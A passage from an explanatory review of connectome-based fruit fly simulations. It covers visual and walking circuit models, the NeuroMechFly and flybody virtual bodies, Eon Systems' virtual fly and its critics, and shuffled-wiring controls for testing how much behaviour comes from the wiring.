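The synapse count $A_{ij}$ comes from the map, and the sign $\sigma_{ab}$ comes from data on neurotransmitters and their receptors. Training sets $\alpha_{ab}$, the strength of one synapse between cell types $a$ and $b$. It also sets a resting voltage and a time constant for each cell type, bringing the total to 734 unknown numbers. Because many neurons in a real fly's early visual system don't spike, the model's neurons don't either. They release more transmitter as their voltage rises above a threshold.

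To find the 734 numbers, the researchers trained the network to estimate how each part of a moving image shifts from moment to moment, using scenes from the computer-animated film *Sintel*. A small second network translated the neurons' activity into an estimate of the motion. This second network received only the activity at a single instant, so the fly circuit had to compare the image over time to detect motion. At each step, an algorithm adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

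Models with very different parameter values might perform the task about equally well, so Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or dimming was known, the group's median prediction was correct. The models also reproduced a central finding of fly neuroscience, that T4 cells respond to bright edges moving in particular directions and T5 cells to dark ones. They correctly predicted that the cells feeding into T4 and T5 have no such preference for direction.

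The individual versions sometimes gave different results. In living flies, one subtype of T4 responds best to upward motion. In some of the 50 versions it had that preference, in some it had the opposite one, and in others it had none. The three groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group with the opposite preference. Good performance on the task therefore makes a model more credible but doesn't guarantee that its cells work like the fly's.

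Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how much the wiring and the training each contributed. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the models still predicted the preference for brightening or dimming well, but they did poorly on direction. Models built only from which cell types connect to which, without the detailed wiring between individual cells, still did poorly after training. The full wiring didn't help much when all excitatory cell types shared one set of parameters and all inhibitory types shared another.

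The fly's sparse wiring may partly explain this success. In a separate test, the researchers built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one using only its task and which neurons were connected. The typical correlation between the original and reconstructed neurons' activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but fell to 0.38 when 80% did. Adding even a noisy estimate of the connection strengths kept the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

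This method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. That is fairly clear for motion detection, but nobody can write down a training task for most of the fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues cite not needing a task as an advantage of their cruder model.

### Searching the nerve cord for a walking rhythm

Neither model includes the ventral nerve cord, which does most of the control of leg movement. Even a headless fly can walk if an experimenter stimulates the right descending neurons, so the cord must contain a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythm, called a central pattern generator. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, searched for this circuit by simulating 4,604 neurons that control the front legs.

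Their model follows each neuron's firing rate, $r_i$, instead of individual spikes:

$$\tau_i\frac{dr_i}{dt} = \left[r_i^{\max}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a_i}{r_i^{\max}}\Big(I_i + b\sum_j w_{ij}r_j - \theta_i\Big)\right)\right]_+ - r_i$$

The sum is the input from other neurons, weighted by signed synapse counts and scaled by a constant $b$, and $I_i$ is any outside stimulation. Above the threshold $\theta_i$, the rate rises with a steepness set by $a_i$, then levels off at $r_i^{\max}$. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. Nobody knows the four properties of each neuron, so the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges, ran the simulation many times, and looked for results that didn't depend on the draw.

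Of 933 excitatory descending neurons activated one by one in simulation, only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. One of the best was DNg100, which earlier experiments had already linked to forward walking. Its rhythm appeared in simulations of both a male and a female nerve cord, and it persisted when the synapse counts were randomly changed by up to about 10%, which is roughly the uncertainty in those counts.

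To find the source of the rhythm, Pugliese and colleagues silenced neurons one at a time and permanently removed those whose loss didn't stop the rhythm. In 62% of 1,024 attempts on the male cord, the same three neurons remained. DNg100 excites the first, E1, which excites the second, E2. E2 excites an inhibitory neuron, I1, which shuts down E1 and E2. With E2 silent, I1 loses its input and stops firing, and the cycle starts again. The female cord usually yielded a four-neuron circuit that included E1 and E2 but had a different inhibitory neuron.

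Two predictions held up in headless flies. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the flies step faster, though the difference between medium and high stimulation was not statistically significant. Activating DNb08, a descending neuron type with no known function, produced rhythmic leg movements that looked like the flailing of an insect with no ground under its feet. The central claim still needs a direct test, because researchers didn't yet have the genetic tools to silence E1 and E2 selectively in a living fly. The simulated rhythm's rough match to a walking fly's step rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate depends on time constants the researchers chose.

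A second team has since found a partly different circuit. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that Salil Bidaye's group traced connections from descending neurons that control walking and arrived at five neurons, one of which is also in the three-neuron circuit. Their study, *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, also presents evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator. Bidaye's circuit includes a possible route for coordinating the left and right legs. In the model by Pugliese and colleagues, the simulated left and right legs kept no consistent timing with each other, and some important leg muscles received no rhythmic signal.

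### What the models leave out

Some of the Shiu model's wrong predictions have identifiable causes. A neuron type named Phantom triggers proboscis extension in living flies but not in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, so in a fly it may trigger extension by stopping that neuron from suppressing the movement. Real neurons often fire without any stimulus, but the model's neurons don't, so Phantom has no ongoing inhibition to remove. The model will have the same problem with any circuit that relies on ongoing inhibition.

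Another type of neuron, Usnea, is necessary for the feeding response in flies, but the model failed to predict this too. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases a neuropeptide. In Usnea alone, they disabled a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been silenced. The model has no neuropeptides or other neuromodulation, a gap that had already proved serious in the worm.

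Neuromodulators and hormones also help set an animal's internal state. A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar more readily than a full one, and Eon Systems says that arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience also change a fly's responses. The Shiu model has no such states, and it doesn't learn. Lappalainen and colleagues do change connection strengths when training their model, but they do this to estimate unknown values, not to simulate learning in the fly.

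All three models also simplify the cells. Each neuron in the Shiu model is a single point, so a synapse at the tip of a long branch has the same effect as one beside the place where spikes start. The other two teams made small corrections. Lappalainen and colleagues split one exceptionally large neuron into separate compartments, and Pugliese and colleagues made larger neurons harder to excite. None of the models includes electrical synapses or the variety of ion channels that lets some real neurons fire in bursts on their own. The walking simulation therefore shows that the wiring could produce a rhythm without such neurons, but a real fly may still use them.

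*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, adds that the strength of a connection probably doesn't increase linearly with synapse count, and that any error in predicting a neuron's transmitter carries into the simulation. It concludes that such integrate-and-fire models can make predictions only about populations of neurons. That seems too strict, given how often Shiu and colleagues were right about particular cell types, but they were mostly answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar. They don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and they warn that it may get precise timing wrong, although a similar model has reproduced the activity of the fly's heading circuit.

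## How is a simulated fly brain connected to a simulated body?

The fly brain models described so far take simulated spikes as input and produce more simulated spikes as output. To make a fly walk across a screen, a developer also needs a simulated body, a way to turn events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, and a way to turn the firing of other neurons into movement. Two research groups have released free models of the fly's body, NeuroMechFly and flybody. Both can move without a connectome, so lifelike walking isn't evidence that a brain model is controlling the legs.

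### NeuroMechFly

A laboratory at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, released a simulated fly body called NeuroMechFly in 2022. The researchers scanned a female fly with X-rays, used the scan to build a three-dimensional model of its outer skeleton, and added joints where the real animal bends. Eon Systems says the model has 87 independent joints. With the first version, researchers could replay the movements of filmed flies to estimate forces that are hard to measure on such a small animal. That version had no sight or smell, and its walking controller was designed for a tethered fly.

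Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024) added senses and free walking in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*. Their version runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine (a program that calculates how solid objects move under forces and collisions). At each step, a controller supplies target angles for the joints, and MuJoCo calculates the forces, the contact between feet and ground, and the body's new position.

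Real flies have sticky pads on their feet. The model imitates them with a force that pulls each foot towards the surface during contact and switches off when the leg swings forward. Without this force, the virtual fly slipped on a 30° slope, but with it the fly could sometimes climb surfaces steeper than vertical.

Each eye contains a camera, and the program reduces its image to 721 patches in a hexagonal grid, about one for each facet of a real fly's eye. Virtual odour sensors on the antennae and on the maxillary palps, a smaller pair of smell organs, measure the strength of each odour there.

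The simulated fly's leg movements come from a real fly. Wang-Chen and colleagues filmed one walking through a small chamber, measured its joint angles over 0.3 seconds, and used them to make a standard step for each pair of legs. Each leg has an oscillator, an equation that repeats a cycle at a set rate, which determines how far the leg is through its step. Links between the six oscillators keep the legs in the right order. The researchers also added two reflexes, which adjust a leg if it drops into a gap or hits an obstacle. Without the reflexes, the oscillators worked equally well on flat ground but poorly on rough ground.

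Two numbers steer the whole body, one for the legs on each side. If $D$ is the number for one side, every oscillator on that side has the amplitude $R$ and frequency $\nu$ given by

$$R = |D| \qquad\qquad \nu = \begin{cases}\nu_0 & \text{if } D > 0\\ -\nu_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\nu_0$ is the normal stepping rate. A smaller $D$ on the left shortens the left legs' steps, and the fly turns left. A negative $D$ makes those legs step backwards, which produces a tight turn.

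This body can do something that looks purposeful with very little computation. To make it chase a black ball, Wang-Chen and colleagues set $D = 1 - 3a$ on each side and kept the result between 0.4 and 1.2. Here $a$ is the ball's distance from the front edge of that eye's view, as a fraction of the whole view. If the ball moves a tenth of the way across the left eye's view, $D$ on the left falls to 0.7, the left legs take shorter steps, and the fly turns towards the ball. The virtual fly followed the ball along an S-shaped path using this formula instead of a simulated brain.

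They also trained an artificial neural network to guide the fly around an obstacle to an attractive smell, and it succeeded in eight of the nine runs they show. In a third task they did use a connectome, by feeding the camera images into the Lappalainen model of the fly's visual system. A hand-written rule then picked out places where the activity of 34 cell types differed sharply from normal, and the program treated those places as another fly and steered towards them. Part of a fly's wiring was already helping to guide a virtual body in a closed loop in 2024, although it supplied only the vision.

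### Flybody

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a body that can also fly. They took a female fly apart, imaged the pieces with a laser-scanning microscope, and reassembled them in MuJoCo as 67 rigid parts with 102 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). Fully simulating the air around beating wings would take too long, so they used formulas that estimate lift and drag from the wings' shape and speed. They adjusted the formulas' coefficients until the model could hover, and it remained stable when they changed the coefficients by 20%.

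An artificial neural network controls the body. For walking, it receives 286 numbers, most of them about the position and movement of the body's parts, along with a command for where the body should go next. It returns 59 control signals. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a score, called the reward. The reward increased as the virtual fly's path and leg movements more closely matched those of a filmed fly. Rewarding imitation helps because learning by exploration alone can produce movements that work but look unnatural, according to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of such models.

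The walking network trained on about 13,000 clips, lasting 64 minutes in total, and needed roughly a billion simulation steps. The flight network needed a tenth as many because it started from a fixed wing-beat pattern and only had to learn small changes to it. It trained on 216 recorded flights, lasting about 43 seconds in total. The recordings were of a larger species, *Drosophila hydei*, for which better data existed.

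On 56 flights it had not trained on, the virtual fly typically stayed within 0.25 mm of the target path and within 5° of the target orientation. It turned as real flies do, by making the left and right wing strokes slightly different. But it changed its wing-beat rate by no more than about 10 beats per second, while the real flies changed theirs by up to 40.

When walking, the simulated fly kept at least three legs on the ground, and more at low speeds, as real flies do. Its orientation was typically within 4° of the target, but Vaxenburg and colleagues report a median position error of 0.4 cm, which is longer than the model's body. It also adjusted its front legs more in left turns than in right turns, which real flies don't do.

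In a further test, the researchers froze the flight network and trained a second network to steer it using low-resolution images from the eyes. The combined system flew along a winding trench without hitting the walls. The walking and flight networks do a similar job to the ventral nerve cord, but Vaxenburg and colleagues don't present them as exact models of it, and they leave the use of connectomes to future work.

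### One cycle of Eon's virtual fly

In Eon's March 2026 video, the virtual fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and starts to eat. Eon built the fly by combining the Shiu brain model, the Lappalainen visual model and the NeuroMechFly body. Philip Shiu, after whom the brain model is named, is now Eon's head of engineering.

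The program alternates between brain and body in steps of 15 milliseconds. It begins each cycle by activating sensory neurons according to what has happened to the virtual fly. Dust that has collected on the fly activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and sugar touching a leg or the proboscis activates sugar-sensing neurons.

The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. A signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to cross each synapse, so it can cross at most eight in that time. Even a neuron firing 100 times a second will usually produce only one or two spikes. A strong response may therefore take several cycles to build up.

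Next, the program reads the activity of a few neurons that earlier experiments had linked to particular behaviours:

| Behaviour | Neurons read |
|---|---|
| Walking forwards | oDN1, for speed |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Cleaning the antennae | Antennal descending neurons, such as aDN1 |
| Feeding | Proboscis motor neurons, specifically MN9 |

Dust usually activates the antennal descending neurons, and sugar usually activates MN9. The program converts this activity into simple commands, such as a walking speed or an instruction to groom. Ready-made controllers turn the commands into joint movements, and MuJoCo simulates the body for 15 milliseconds. If the fly has reached a new taste cue or touched the food by then, the next cycle starts with different sensory input.

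The brain model can change its commands every 15 milliseconds, or about nine times during a standard 135-millisecond NeuroMechFly step. That is probably often enough for walking. Eon acknowledges that it may be too slow for some behaviours. Flight is a likely example, since a fruit fly beats its wings about three times in 15 milliseconds.

### What Eon chose by hand and what it left out

The connectome doesn't specify how fast a taste neuron should fire when a leg touches sugar, or how sharply the body should turn when DNa02 fires at a given rate. Eon chose these values by hand and describes such choices as "somewhat arbitrary". With different values, the same brain activity could produce a wider turn or a slower walk. The company suggests recording from descending neurons in living flies to find out how their firing rates relate to movement.

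Reading so few neurons is another simplification, because many descending neurons work in groups. Some activate other descending neurons, so a command that seems to come from one cell may depend on dozens. Eon expects that its few signals produce recognisable behaviour in a much simpler way than a real fly does.

Accounts differ on how the walking controller works. Eon says that it slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing controllers and that these "have been trained by imitation learning". But the walking controllers that Wang-Chen and colleagues published are oscillators that replay recorded steps, without training. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts Eon's approach with projects that relied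 on such techniques. Eon hasn't published enough detail to show which account is right. In all of them, the controller, not the connectome, coordinates the six legs.

Feeding has a more direct link to the brain model, because MN9 is a motor neuron. But the published version of NeuroMechFly had no feeding behaviour, and Eon's technical post doesn't explain how activity in MN9 moves the virtual proboscis.

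Vision has little effect on the virtual fly's behaviour. The Lappalainen model calculates how the visual neurons would respond to the scene, and the program passes that activity to the matching neurons in the brain model. The visual neurons flicker in the video, but Eon calls their activity "decorative". In the brain model on its own, neurons that detect an approaching object do activate descending neurons involved in escape, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape response.

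Some later demonstrations also made little use of vision. The developer of the fly that played the video game *Beat Saber* in September 2026 said the fly had been overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Mineault found that most demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run a complete loop from sensation to movement. Judging by its technical post, Eon's fly has such a loop for taste and touch.

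The largest omission is the ventral nerve cord. FlyWire doesn't include it, so Eon had no wiring for the cord's roughly 15,000 neurons. Eon compares its method to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for predicting where the fly will go, but the fly's equivalent of the engine includes a large part of its nervous system, which does much more than carry out commands from the brain. The map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord by Bates and colleagues revealed many local circuits that connect a body part's sensory neurons to the neurons controlling the same part. Weaker long-range connections link these circuits to each other and to the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. Eon's controllers replace both the local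 circuits and the long-range connections.

Eon lists the nerve cord as a useful addition, but its motor neurons would also need simulated muscles to control. NeuroMechFly v2 and flybody both move their joints with idealised motors, and Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against treating the signals to those motors as biologically meaningful. *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) describes a version of NeuroMechFly with anatomically detailed leg muscles, which could eventually be used instead.

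Because the controllers do so much, the video is weak evidence about the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on Eon's claims, points out that the connectome could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The result would look much the same on screen. Without using a connectome, Wang-Chen and colleagues had already produced a similar-looking video of a fly finding its way to a smell. Unlike the script, the brain model in Eon's fly carries a signal through the mapped wiring from the antennae or taste organs to the right output neurons. Shiu and colleagues had already tested the model on this task in 2024, without a body.

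### The announcement and the technical post

Eon's public claims went further than its description of the method. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross released the first video and wrote, in text that Human Progress reprinted, that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". On 8 March the chief executive, Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly" and called the result "a real uploaded animal". But he acknowledged that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons that move the fly's body, because nobody had scanned the body, and that the virtual fly couldn't form long-term memories, because its connections never change.

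The technical post followed on 10 March. It describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" that combines parts other researchers had published. Andregg had written that the fly's accuracy showed how much information the brain's architecture captures, but the post cautions that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour. According to the post, a wider range will probably require more learning, more detailed motor connections and more recordings from living flies. Shiu later told The Transmitter that he might prefer to call the model a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

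The post didn't satisfy the scientists who spoke to The Verge for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Shahab Bakhtiari, who runs a neuroscience and AI lab at the University of Montreal, wanted a technical report with the code and simulation settings so that others could reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, whose team mapped the female fly's brain and nerve cord, noted that the virtual fly does not fly and said that Eon should compare its behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures.

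Eon presented a poster on the project at a neuroscience conference in 2025, but it doesn't appear to have published a paper on the fly since the March post. Without the sensory firing rates, the rules that convert neural activity into movement, and the modified controllers, other researchers can't rebuild the same fly with scrambled wiring and see whether its behaviour changes.

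## How much of the behaviour comes from the wiring?

A virtual fly may walk well because of its connectome, or because its makers trained another part of the program to do so. About two weeks after Eon announced its virtual fly, a team at the University of Washington released a model that combined a fly's body with a worm's nervous system. It showed that good walking proves little about the connectome's role.

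### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx*, by Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe, Lawrence Hu and John Tuthill, describes a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons connected to the simulated fly body flybody. The body's 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing, and send the readings to the simulated neurons. A trained network then converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators, which turn the joints of the six legs.

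No part of the worm simulation is trained. Its neurons respond with graded activity instead of spikes. The strength of each connection depends on its synapse count, and its sign depends on the sending neuron's neurotransmitter.

The link from body to brain makes no biological sense. The researchers mixed the 148 readings at random and sent a different mixture to each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what that neuron normally detects. A neuron that senses chemicals in a real worm might therefore receive a blend of joint angles from a fly's legs.

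In outline, each step of the simulation looks like this:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t,\,P s_t) \qquad\qquad u_t = D_\theta(m_t)$$

$s_t$ stands for the 148 sensor readings, $P$ for the random mixing, $x_t$ for the state of the worm's neurons and $F$ for the fixed rules for how that state changes. The decoder, $D_\theta$, compresses the motor neurons' activity, $m_t$, into 16 numbers and expands those into the 42 leg commands, $u_t$. Training changes only the decoder's settings, $\theta$. The researchers used deep reinforcement learning to adjust them until the legs moved like those of filmed flies.

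The virtual fly walked with lifelike joint angles and coordination between its legs. The worm's wiring doesn't have to contain anything about walking for this to work. The activity of the worm's neurons depends on what the legs have just done, so different moments in a step produce different patterns in the motor neurons. A flexible decoder can learn which commands should follow each pattern. Engineers call this reservoir computing. They leave a network with rich activity fixed and train only the part that reads it.

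Brunton's team calls the model biologically meaningless. Worms wriggle and have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The simulated worm neurons are active, but nobody can learn anything from their activity about the same neurons in a real worm. The team also argues that training the worm's connections would have made the problem worse, because training would then have produced even more of the behaviour.

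### The reviewers' objections

*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three reviews. The editors judged the evidence for its basic claim solid but wanted more analysis. According to the paper, a randomly connected network could have done as well as the worm connectome. One reviewer pointed out that the researchers hadn't tested this, and suggested replacing the connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple dynamical system. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommended the same kind of control in comments to *The Transmitter*. He thought a network of about 300 neurons would contain enough randomness for a decoder to map its activity to leg movements.

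The missing test doesn't affect the main result, since one example is enough to show that a model can walk like a fly without a fly's brain. But without it, we don't know whether the worm's wiring helped. Another reviewer suggested that it might have, because worms crawl in rhythmic waves and flies walk in rhythmic steps, so the decoder may have converted a rhythm generated by the worm's circuit into steps. Brunton's team attributes the cyclic activity in the worm's neurons to signals coming back from the stepping legs. That is plausible, but to confirm it they would have to cut those signals and see whether any rhythm remained.

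The same reviewer suspected that walking is an easy case, because many different circuits can produce a rhythm, and that holding a sense of direction might be harder. Researchers have since tested this in a pilot for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), training models with real and shuffled wiring from the fly's compass to hold a heading. The compass is a circuit in the central complex, a region at the midline of the insect brain that tracks heading and steers the animal towards goals. Over 40 time steps, models with 70% of their connections moved did as well as those with the real wiring. So training can also hide the difference between real and shuffled wiring in a task without rhythm.

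The models did differ in their internal activity. In a living fly, the compass represents headings as positions around a ring. All four successfully trained models with real wiring developed such a ring, and none of the 12 shuffled ones did. The reviewer also asked whether Brunton's team, if they had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections, could have told from the trained model alone whether it was meaningful. The pilot was small, but its compass results suggest that they would also have needed to compare the model's internal activity with a fly's.

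### Training a controller with a fly's wiring

A fly's wiring might still control a fly's body better than other wiring does. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FlyGM, a controller for flybody in which signals travel between neurons only along the connections in FlyWire.

For walking, FlyGM receives 1,253 numbers describing the body, its target path and a low-resolution view from the eyes. A trained encoder compresses them into 32 numbers and gives the same 32 to every input neuron. Each neuron then adds up the signals from the neurons that connect to it, weighted by signed synapse counts. A small trained network, shared by all the neurons, calculates each neuron's new state from that sum and from trained numbers specific to that neuron. A trained decoder converts the states of the output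 neurons into 59 commands for the body. Jin and colleagues first trained the whole system to imitate an existing flybody controller, then improved it by reinforcement learning.

They trained other controllers in the same way for comparison. One had rewired connections that preserved each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. Another had completely random connections, and a third was a conventional neural network with no connectome. FlyGM learned to imitate the existing controller in fewer training steps than any of these, and imitated it more accurately. It also did better after reinforcement learning. The table gives the average error in the body's orientation, in degrees:

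| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 radians/s | Turning at 7 radians/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM with all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random connections | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Conventional network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The main comparison is uneven because FlyGM used signed synapse counts, while the rewired and random networks gave every connection the same strength. The second row of the table shows the results without that advantage. In the fastest turn, FlyGM's lead over the rewired connectome shrinks from 5.3° to 2.6°, so about half of it came from the signs and counts. In slow, straight walking, the lead stays at about 3°, and the pattern of connections seems to account for all of it.

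Jin and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a fly's wiring is a useful starting point for training, but much weaker evidence that the trained controller works like a fly. Every input neuron receives the same 32 numbers, whether it comes from the eye or detects taste. FlyWire also doesn't include the nerve cord, so the trained decoder has to do the cord's job. Jin and colleagues also count glutamate as excitatory, the choice that ruined the response to bitter tastes in the Shiu model, yet their signed synapse counts still improved turning.

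A conventional network can control this body, although the one in the table learned less well under this training procedure. The controller that FlyGM learned to imitate was itself a conventional network with the same layout, four layers of 512 units.

A network with the fly's real wiring also did better than rewired versions when trained on tasks designed for humans. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained the strengths of all 25.6 million connections in the MaleCNS map, starting from random values and keeping the inputs and outputs fixed. The network learned to do sums with totals up to 100 and got 92.8% of new ones right, compared with 67.9% for rewired versions. In a language task, it matched descriptions of touches on a fly's legs to the order in which they happened. It scored 61.6%, compared with 44.2% for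 the rewired versions and about 17% for guessing.

Flies don't need to add numbers, so this advantage can't come from a behaviour stored in the wiring. It more likely comes from a general feature of the network. One candidate is two-way connections. About 30% of the connections in the real map have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired networks. Another is that signals in the real map pass through more neurons between the sensory neurons and the output. Cho and colleagues suggest testing rewired networks that preserve these features.

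### The September 2026 demonstrations

*Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the release of the MaleCNS data to 8 June 2026, but the demonstrations began after the paper in *Cell* drew attention to the map on 3 September. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) collects examples that developers produced within two weeks, including virtual flies playing *Doom* and *Minecraft*, parallel parking, trading bitcoin and cutting doner kebab.

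Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, showed a simulated fly in *Minecraft* on 5 September. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), events in the game stimulate the model, and its activity influences which action the fly takes, such as flying, grooming or looking for food. Rules written by people help turn that activity into behaviour. This kind of design doesn't require learning. Sensible behaviour could come from the wiring or the rules, and running the same rules with shuffled wiring would help show which is responsible.

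The *Beat Saber* fly learned only one track, so its movements are probably closer to a memorised routine than to a response to the approaching blocks.

Mineault describes two other designs. In one, the developer trains a very flexible network on top of the connectome to choose the actions, much as Brunton's team did with the worm. In the other, the developer trains the connectome itself with backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how to change each connection to reduce the error. This keeps the fly's pattern of connections, but their strengths are learned from the game. Mineault thinks the connectome is "beside the point" in both designs, which is fair if the aim is to learn about flies. But the results from Cho and colleagues suggest that the wiring may still affect how well the network learns in the second design.

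The *Doom* fly is more interesting, because its learning is meant to happen inside the simulated nervous system. According to TechSpot, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a program by the software engineer Alex Wormuth maps the resulting activity to the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells called PPL101. In a living fly, these cells help the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain regions that learn the value of stimuli, to associate a stimulus with punishment. Wormuth published the code and asked whether the fly would learn to survive.

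Stimulating dopamine cells won't teach a model anything unless its developer also adds a rule for how dopamine changes synapses, since the map doesn't contain one. Even with such a rule, the untuned wiring may not distinguish one situation from another. Minnick and colleagues had this problem when they simulated a female fly's brain and nerve cord with the Shiu model's settings. Any odour activated about 68% of the main neurons in the mushroom bodies, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. When they trained the model to avoid one odour, its response to a second, unrelated odour weakened just as much. To make the learning more specific, they had to weaken one class of synapse in the smell pathway to 15% of its original strength. The *Doom* fly uses a different map and different senses, but it could easily have a similar problem.

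Some of the other demonstrations come with modest claims. In Jessica Paquette's video of a fly brain playing *Super Mario 64*, Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls. Gizmodo reports that Paquette described the code as "100% vibe coded with GPT Astra", meaning that an AI model wrote all of it.

### What to scramble

Several of these comparisons use shuffled wiring, but there are many ways to shuffle a connectome. Each preserves some features and destroys others, so each tests something different:

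| Change to the network | What it preserves | If performance falls, what seems to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the strengths among the existing connections | Which neurons connect | The strengths of particular connections |
| Make all strengths equal but keep the signs | Which neurons connect, and which connections excite or inhibit | Differences in strength |
| Swap connections between neurons | Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | Which partners each neuron has |
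| Swap connections only in the interior | Every connection from a sensory neuron or to a motor output, as well as those numbers | The wiring between the senses and the outputs |
| Build a random network of the same size | The number of neurons and connections | Some feature of the wiring, though not which one |

*Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) describes tests of the worm's wiring with the first three kinds of change, including a combination of shuffled strengths and swapped connections. Brunton's team could run the same tests on the sphinx.

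How the wiring is shuffled can reverse the conclusion. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) compressed the FlyWire brain into 512 groups of neurons plus 1,000 mushroom-body cells and used it to control simple simulated animals searching for food. Mutation and selection improved the animals over 600 generations. By the end, those with standard shuffled wiring did better than those with the fly's wiring, which might suggest that the fly's wiring is worse than chance.

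Park traced the difference to a side effect of shuffling. In the connectome, only 0.012% of the output from the smell receptors goes directly to the descending neurons that control movement. Standard shuffling raised this to more than 10%, giving the animals a shortcut from smell to movement that was useful in their simple world. When Park preserved the connections at both ends and shuffled only the interior, the two groups ended up performing about equally well. Adding the shortcut to the fly's wiring also made it evolve better, while a control that rewired the same places without creating shortcuts did not help.

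The network's settings can matter as much as the shuffle. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) cites a study in which a human connectome outperformed 1,000 rewired versions on a memory task when the researchers set the network near the boundary between stable and chaotic activity. On either side of that boundary, the rewired versions did better unless the researchers penalised each network for the amount of wiring it used. A comparison at a single setting could therefore have favoured either the real wiring or the rewired versions.

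### Wiring with nothing trained

If a model has no trained parts, researchers can't mistake the effects of training for those of the wiring. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg-control parts of the nerve cord without any trained parts, using both MaleCNS and an earlier map of a male fly's cord. They stimulated only DNg100, the descending neuron linked to forward walking, and recorded only from leg motor neurons. They fixed the connection strengths from the synapse counts. For each network, real or rewired, they chose three overall settings using the same search through 132 combinations.

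They measured rhythm and coordination separately. For coordination, they looked at 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups, one of which straightens a joint while the other bends it:

$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{p=1}^{20} G_p\,\big[-\rho(e_p, f_p)\big]$$

Here $e_p$ and $f_p$ are the activities of the motor neurons for the two opposing groups in pair $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. $G_p$ is 1 if the activity of both groups varies substantially and 0 otherwise. The score reaches 1 if all the pairs alternate perfectly and falls below zero if opposing muscles tend to pull together.

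Many rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real ones. In the search for settings, 19 of the 40 rewired versions of MaleCNS beat the real wiring's best rhythm. But none matched its coordination, for which the real network scored 0.31 and the best rewired version 0.15. In the older map, the real network scored 0.17 and no rewired version exceeded 0.08. The rhythm results suggest that a rhythm doesn't need any particular wiring. So in the case of the sphinx, even if the worm circuit did supply a rhythm, a random network might have done the same.

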